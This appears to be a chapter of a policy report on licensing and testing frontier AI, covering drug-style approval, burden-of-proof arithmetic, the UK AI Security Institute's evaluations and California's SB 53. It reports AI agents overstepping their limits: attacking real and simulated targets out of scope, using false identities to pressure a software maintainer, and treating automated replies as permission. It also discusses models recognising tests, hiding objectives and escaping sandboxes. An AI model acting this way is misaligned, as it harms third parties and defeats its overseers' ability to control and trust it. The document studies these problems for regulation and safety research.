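The regulator must first be able to find the firms. This is fairly easy for frontier AI, because only a few well-known companies can afford to train the largest models, and cloud providers could notice an unreported training run from the amount of computing power it uses. It could become harder if training gets cheaper, or if many small groups learn to modify existing models in dangerous ways. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is some evidence against this worry, because Europe's rules were once less strict than those of the United States but moved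 towards the American standard without lowering it.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A company can retrain a model slightly after approval, or connect it to software that gives it new tools, and either change may alter what it can do. Someone must then decide whether it is still the model that the regulator approved. The FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about another. The business that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may not know enough to test it properly. AI also has no profession yet comparable to the licensed doctors who decide whether a patient should take a drug.

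The biggest obstacle to drug-style approval of frontier models is measuring their risks. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than that, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. Developers look for dangers by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms, and note that the tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A large inspection system also backed those tests, and US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

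Some claims about a model's capabilities can be tested with a control group. Researchers could ask one group of novices to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another to plan it with only a search engine, then compare the results. There is no obvious equivalent for loss of control. If the worry is that a system might seize power once it is in use everywhere, researchers would have no population without the system to use as a control group.

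A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms no one, but a model that fails its tests is still a file that someone could steal, and its developer might keep using it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs or the operation of large data centres, before there is a finished model to test.

They conclude that approval faces two main obstacles. A regulator would struggle to enforce rigorous testing and restrictions on development and, perhaps more importantly, would have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

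### Amodei's aviation model and Ball's objections

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked for something close to drug-style approval, which would cover his own company, the maker of the Claude models. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should go through mandatory testing and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. His preferred analogy was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

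In the same essay he complains that the FDA and its European counterpart are too sceptical of new drugs. They typically take seven or eight years to process a candidate, and he expects AI to overload them with good ones. He wants tougher regulation for AI itself than for most things that AI will help to invent. The pace of drug approval would in any case be far too slow for AI. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June gave federal officials up to a month to vet a model before its release (Fortune, 2026).

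Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. By contrast, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, issued eight days earlier, could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

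Dean Ball had already argued against FDA-style licensing in April, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and River Page of The Free Press reported in June that he was joining OpenAI, so he now has a commercial interest in the outcome, as Amodei does. Ball struggles to imagine one licensing body understanding the wide range of risks that general-purpose AI creates. He also thinks that licensing would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology in one place, where the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on officials. He would rather have disclosure rules, government testing for national security risks, and private organisations that check companies' claims.

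Amodei's proposal answers the objection about scope by limiting the regulator to four risks. That makes the job more manageable, but the regulator would have no grounds to stop a model that was dangerous in some other way. Amodei writes that when his own company, Anthropic, gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, minor items are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic expects the four categories to change, but a law is much harder to revise than a company policy. It also wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

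Events soon gave some support to Ball's worry about power. Trump's order had explicitly barred mandatory licensing (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and barred all foreigners from using them, including those living in the United States. An official told Axios that the department had acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and about two weeks later the government lifted the controls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, called the result a licensing regime that the government officially denied having, and said officials were apparently making up the rules as they went.

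The episode badly fails the legibility test. Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Without a published standard or any report of an expert evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government held back a real danger for two weeks or reacted to a rival's exaggeration.

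The country might still be better off with a licensing law. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the informal version might be worse, because a formal agency has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Ball objects on the assumption that the state lacks this power until Congress grants it, but the export controls suggest that the executive branch already has much of it. A statute might therefore limit the power as well as confer it. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review, and lawmakers could require it to sue instead of imposing penalties itself.

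### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows whether an AI system is safe, the outcome depends on who must supply the proof. If developers must prove safety and none of them can, the regulator refuses every application, which amounts to a halt. If the regulator must prove danger and can't, it has to approve every system. The FDA has used mild versions of both rules. After 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the agency didn't object in time, but since 1962 it has had to wait for the agency's approval.

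To see how much a test changes this, suppose again that 25% of the systems developers submit are unsafe, and that the regulator has the better of the two invented tests from earlier, which catches 90% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. One possible law allows release only if the chance that a system is unsafe is below 1%. Another lets the regulator block a system only if it is more likely than not to be unsafe.

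| What the regulator knows | Chance the system is unsafe | Developer must show a risk below 1% | Regulator must show that danger is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the average | 25% | Refuse | Approve |
| The system failed the test | 86% | Refuse | Refuse |
| The system passed the test | 3.4% | Refuse | Approve |

If developers must prove that a system is safe, the test makes no difference. It is a fairly good test, but even a system that passes is more than three times as risky as the law allows, so no system can be approved and the rule works as a halt. The halt would end if somebody built a test that caught about 97% of unsafe systems. The test matters a great deal if the regulator must instead prove that a system is unsafe, because without it the regulator couldn't stop any release.

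The threshold for approval depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *H* be the harm from approving an unsafe system and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. If *p* is the chance that a system is unsafe, approval is worthwhile on average only when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1%. People who think the harm could be human extinction will set it far lower, and people who expect ordinary accidents will set it higher, so much of the argument over the burden of proof comes from disagreement about the stakes.

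Showing that a system meets a low limit also takes a lot of evidence. If a system misbehaves with probability *r* each time it runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*r*. A developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to claim that it is below one in a million. AI developers have an advantage over drug firms because they can automate three million tests, while no drug firm could recruit three million patients. But the calculation only works if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

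Amodei's essay doesn't make entirely clear who would bear the burden of proof. In one sentence he wants the government to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which sounds like a burden on developers. In another the government may block a model if it is determined to present unacceptable risks, which sounds like a burden on the state. Under one of the options that Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers, the agency could act only if required documents were missing; if the evaluator was unqualified, had conflicts of interest, or lacked time or access; or if the company's assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could not act on its own assessment of risk.

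These rules would treat two kinds of ignorance differently. If an evaluator can't judge a model because the company withheld access, the agency can act against the company. If the evaluator had full access but can't judge the model because nobody knows how, the rules as written don't clearly allow the agency to act. Its power to do so would depend largely on whether "we cannot rule it out" counts as finding a significant risk. MIRI's argument is about this second kind of ignorance, so a regime that approved models in such cases would miss the danger that most worries MIRI.

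Even a strict burden of proof on developers would differ from the halt MIRI wants. If the law controls only release, a company could keep training more powerful models and using them internally. But it would have a financial reason to work out how to prove a model safe, because it couldn't sell the model until it did.

### Regulators that refuse too much

The table assumes that officials apply the law as written. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander writes that real regulators tend to err on the side of caution, usually preventing bad things but also preventing good ones. His examples include San Francisco, which approves very little housing, and the FDA, whose delays he blames for hundreds of thousands of deaths. He also says that since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, the United States has had no major nuclear accident, but the commission has allowed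 almost no new plants. If AI regulators behaved the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop, but the systems they approved would be safe.

His nuclear example is weaker than he suggests. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 while the commission was regulating it, though it released little radiation. Cost and competition from other fuels also helped stop new construction. The general pattern is still plausible, because people blame officials much more readily for a drug that kills patients than for one that arrives years late.

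MIRI's own leaders make the same complaint about the FDA. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agency seems to kill far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by keeping out dangerous ones. They think humanity regulates many technologies far too much, and that it would be tragic to obstruct medicine, housing and energy while leaving superintelligence alone. They see overcautious regulation as evidence that a ban is achievable.

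The same evidence counts against part of Soares's case. He expects AI officials would find it socially hard to keep saying "no" when they could not name the insight that every applicant was missing. Kelsey didn't have to name one, because the law let her answer that the data were inadequate. She was right to hold out even though she did not yet know what the drug did to unborn children. A statute that put the burden of proof on developers could let an AI official give the same answer.

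It is less certain how long officials could keep refusing approval. The FDA approves many drugs, which probably makes its refusals easier to accept. A regulator that refused every frontier model for years would face pressure from some of the world's richest companies and millions of their customers, and could point only to disasters that had not happened. Even the two-week restriction on Fable had a commercial cost. Kahn wrote that it forced potential customers of American frontier models to recognise that relying on them for anything essential might be unwise.

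Alexander gives two reasons why a cautious regulator might still fail. First, an AI might deliberately trick officials into thinking it was safe. Caution would not help much then, because even a strict examiner passes a candidate who answers everything correctly. Second, an AI might be dangerous during testing, before anyone had approved it. A drug in an early trial can generally harm only the people who take it, so the FDA can safely wait for results before it decides. If a model could escape or cause harm during testing, officials would have to decide before the company trained it, using forecasts instead of test results.

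## The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models

Testing frontier models well requires staff who understand them and have early access to them. The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to do this work. AISI is the best evidence that a state can acquire the necessary expertise.

AISI says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Several of its leaders used to run teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The autumn 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK.

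Leading companies also let AISI test models before release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This suggests a public body can keep up with AI releases, at least when it only has to report what it measured.

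AISI doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it could not enforce such a decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power even to make companies share their models. It relies on the companies' goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider insecure. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to some models.

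AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. The Star and Mint report that its funding is about $10 million a year. At the exchange rate The Star used, AISI's annual budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. The two bodies have worked together since 2024, when they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyberattacks.

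CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. So the American government has been more willing than the British government to restrict a model, though it has built up less testing expertise.

### What models can do

Much of AISI's published testing concerns what models can do, especially in cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range imitates a 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10.

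A single success would be enough to refute a claim that Mythos Preview could not carry out a complete attack of this kind. But ten attempts are too few to rank similar models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 about a quarter of the time.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

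Those conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that it had disabled the safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that the network was small and had no real users. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The results therefore don't show that either model could break into any well-defended organisation.

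In other ways the test may understate the danger. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). AISI had earlier found that measured capability changes when testers let a model use more computation. A regulator can therefore rely more on the successes than on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures.

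Capabilities also proved easier to measure than to predict. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it the first time AISI used it. A regulator that had to approve training runs in advance would depend on forecasts like this one, so the error is a bad sign for that kind of approval, though it matters much less for a regulator that tests finished models.

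AISI also measures how well safeguards resist attempts to get around them. In December 2025 its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Yet the testers eventually got around the safeguards of every system they tried. These tests can usefully show that a safeguard has become harder to defeat, even if nobody can show that it is unbeatable.

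### The July runs

A test of a model's abilities sometimes also reveals how it will behave. In July 2026 AISI set out to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It did 122 runs across seven models, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations (AISI's *Incident Report*). Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, about 3% of its runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world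 harm.

The runs were evidence about propensity, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They refute any claim that these models would never deceive real people to complete a task, but they don't show how often the models would do so in ordinary use, because AISI had removed the normal filters and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the task could not be solved without leaving the permitted area. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain what they could do with the internet connection. AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

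AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. If the agent thought the people it was deceiving were fictional, its behaviour would be less alarming, but those people would be no safer.

The incident also bears out Scott Alexander's warning that an AI might be dangerous while a regulator is still testing it. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI found it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It has since tightened its controls, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It plans to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

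Even an expert public body can therefore make a serious mistake in judging how to test models safely. The institute learned from this one because nobody was badly hurt, and supporters of regulation expect expertise to grow through such lessons. MIRI would object that the same mistake with a much more capable model might leave no one able to learn from it.

### Two tests with opposite results

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI deliberately tested for this kind of behaviour by placing the model in simulations where it could attack software outside the limits of its task. OpenAI's cyber filters were off. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2% (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems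 were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other simulated targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A score that counted only the requests would have made this look like a safety improvement, because it would have missed how Astra treated the replies.

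OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. The company built it after agents from one of its evaluations attacked another company in July. It tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its target 48% of the time, and Astra, also without them, 0%. In a separate simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

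All these results could be accurate. The tasks differed, and a model that stays within limits in one setting may not do so in another. OpenAI designed its test with the July incident in mind, and training against similar situations could lower the score on that test without removing the wider tendency to exceed limits. AISI's simulations may also have exaggerated the problem, because the model might have detected that its targets were not real.

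These conflicting results make a good case for having a public tester. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's scope test would have concluded that Astra had stopped exceeding its limits, while AISI found that it exceeded them more than four times as often as its predecessor. But an official deciding whether to approve Astra would have needed to know which test better predicted its behaviour in use, and neither test shows that. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

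AISI says its methods, which draw on what went wrong in earlier incidents, could work at a much larger scale. That would help a regulator catch known failures that recur in new models. AISI says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is "an urgent and open technical question".

### How much a clean test proves

All these tests found something. A developer seeking approval would want to submit tests that found nothing, which are harder to interpret. If all 122 of the July runs had been clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/122, or about 2.5%, by the earlier rule that *n* clean runs limit the rate to about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. AISI would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

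AISI could afford 30,000 runs. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy was $168, so 30,000 would cost about $5 million, or 6% of AISI's annual budget. They would take about 19 days if AISI ran 1,000 at a time and each lasted 15.4 hours, the median for that model. But even a misbehavior rate of 1 in 10,000 might be too high. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could misbehave about 100 times a day.

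The rule also requires the runs to be independent, and some of the July runs were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Ten runs that affect one another provide less information about a failure rate than ten independent runs.

The rule's most important assumption is that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the test runs, only the remaining 1 − *a* show how it behaves in use, so the limit rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). One row of the table uses 16%, the share of a coding test in which Anthropic's internal tools found signs that a model had recognised the test, and the other rows use invented shares.

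| Share of test runs the model recognises | Highest failure rate consistent with 122 clean runs | Clean runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 30,000 |
| 16% | 2.9% | 36,000 |
| 90% | 25% | 300,000 |
| 99% | No useful limit | 3 million |
| 100% | No useful limit | No number is enough |

If a model recognized that it was being tested in 16% of runs, the effect would be small and a regulator could make up for it with a few thousand more runs, but at 99% the test would be nearly useless. So the regulator has to know the share at least roughly, and it may change with each new model or test.

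AISI has some evidence that it is hard to hide a test from a capable model. In April 2026 it reported that it had put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. A model that can learn this much could probably tell that it was being tested, though this doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it learned.

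AISI named "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of its September work on Astra, because the model may have acted differently after noticing that its surroundings weren't real. A model might behave better if it recognises a test of its character, or worse if it thinks its targets are just part of a game, so it is hard to say whether 29.2% is too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do in use.

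Tests can miss some failures even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. Anthropic found it hard to test in a short period how the model would behave over long tasks with network access. The paper concludes that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A regulator could judge whether a company does those things, but would rely on people to notice a failure before it caused irreversible harm.

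### Claims that behaviour cannot verify

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will resist early steps towards loss of control, and that its catastrophic capabilities have limits. Evaluators mostly supply records of how the model behaved. But a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators can't use the record to tell them apart.

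A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the type of evidence offered does not support it. A fragile claim may still be true, but officials may treat it as better supported than it is.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural testing is enough to show that a model has a capability, and to put limits on measurable problems such as demographic bias or poor performance under specified changes. They also think it is often adequate for moderate risks that evaluators can break into narrow, testable parts. A model that succeeds on AISI's cyber ranges shows that it has the capability being tested. If it fails, evaluators can keep trying, but further attempts don't help in the same way with a model that conceals its aims whenever it suspects a test.

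The paper compares the access that governance documents seem to require with the access independent evaluators can get. Its scale of access runs from observing outputs to reading documentation, partial access to a model's internals, full access to them, and finally officials embedded in the developer. Seth and Sankarapu looked at 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks and described seven in detail. For all seven, evaluators had too little access to check every claim.

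That comparison is weaker than the logical argument, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against their primary legal text, and deciding what access a law implies takes judgment. They also acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even when nobody can verify the safety claim behind it. Even if they have misread several laws, the problem of two models with identical test records remains.

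One objection is that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on the basis of tests and safety cases, although no test can cover every situation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. Nobody can yet identify comparable limits for a frontier model. The reply seems right for hidden objectives, but it is weaker for narrow risks where testers know what failure would look like. Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases for those risks.

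Another objection is that regulators could judge a model's safety without knowing its goals. A developer could restrict what the model can access, monitor its actions and argue that these controls would keep people safe even if it were misaligned. AISI studies such controls, and a regulator might find them much easier to inspect than a model's goals. But the argument fails if the controls fail, and AISI warned in September that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Controls could therefore help a regulator approve today's models without giving it a way to approve a superintelligence.

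Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behaviour alone. AISI found a worrying tendency in Astra before release without looking inside the model, which is a small step towards that standard. But Astra was pursuing the task it had been given, so AISI had not uncovered a hidden objective. Behaviour can also show that a problem exists, as it did here, but a model in which testers find no problem is harder to judge.

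### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour is not enough, a regulator could examine the computations that produce it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, have had some success with this, for example by using linear probes. These are simple statistical classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect, for example, an intention to deceive. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

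Even with those impressive figures, an inspector would have a lot of work if deception were rare. Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. It would still cut the number of responses to examine closely from a million to about 10,000.

The probe also might not work on a new model. Researchers need examples of known deception to train and test it, and a model that deceives in an unfamiliar way might not produce the same signal. A developer could, perhaps unintentionally, train a model to avoid triggering the probe without making the model less deceptive. Even a probe that gives consistent results may be detecting something other than deception.

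Access to training data also appears to help. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams looked for an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with interpretability tools did markedly better than a team without access to the data. Training records might also show when a tendency first appeared. In the earlier example, the people who ran the training could see the model gradually learn to write nothing but "yes", but an inspector who saw only one version of the model could have missed it.

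Developers' records are also far larger than anything AISI produces in its own tests. After a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, finding no further incidents as severe. A search of that size can find rare failures that 122 runs would miss. But Anthropic was checking itself with its own model, so the result would be more convincing if AISI could repeat the search with a different model.

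Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would supply three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether they cause the behaviour. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce all three inside a secure computing environment, using pass marks set in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

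At present this could work only on a limited scale. Seth and Sankarapu think evaluators could run probes and smaller versions of the other experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Running the full experiments in secure environments is still prohibitively expensive for models above about 400 billion parameters, and developers may not want to hand over the original model for comparison. Some promising interpretability methods have also performed worse than simple probes in practical tests. Evaluators can therefore use internal evidence to help investigate a specific suspicion, but they can't yet use it to certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective.

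If the trial failed, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the safety claims they ask developers to prove. MIRI would presumably answer that regulators would then no longer be asking about hidden objectives, which are the main danger. Both sides agree that nobody should sign a statement the evidence can't support, but MIRI would also stop the development that makes the statement necessary.

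### Who checks AISI?

Outsiders can follow some of AISI's work because it publishes many of its results, releases its testing software and disclosed its July failure in detail. But other researchers usually can't repeat its most important tests, because companies give AISI versions of their models that the public can't use. AISI staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that although Anthropic and AISI had both published evaluations of Mythos Preview, third parties could not reproduce the safety claims about it, and key parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted.

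AISI depends on companies for access, so it might also hesitate to embarrass them. Its reports on Mythos 5 and Astra are some evidence that it doesn't, although outsiders cannot see what it leaves out. AISI has no product to sell, which gives it an advantage over the applicants Soares worried about, who would have little reason to admit how much they don't know.

AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also believed, though they were highly uncertain, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. This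 supports MIRI's premise that nobody can yet verify alignment, but it counts against the idea that officials would be unable to recognise or admit their own ignorance.

The letter did not stop any company from releasing a model. When AISI published its Zero Energy results two days later, OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards.

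In Mint, a Bloomberg columnist argues that AISI should get real authority, because monitoring a dangerous technology is of little use if nobody can stop it. But companies volunteer their models partly because AISI can't block them. If Parliament gave AISI that power without the right to demand access, companies would have a reason to stop sharing their models.

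## California's disclosure law and the use of private auditors

AISI sees only what companies choose to show it. California requires some disclosure, but the state mostly gets documents rather than access to models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill. That bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build an emergency shut-off, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis described SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

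### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

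A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages these risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's response when a model reaches one, its protections against theft, and the risks of using models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

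Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

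The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception

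That leaves out a lot of alarming behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and a developer in that position could argue that it had nothing to report unless the agents had also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes. Christiano and Barnett expect regulators and researchers to learn from small failures before a large one, but regulators can't do that if developers don't have to report the small ones.

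Whistleblowers might fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

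Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the duties to publish and report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### Judging a company by its own plan

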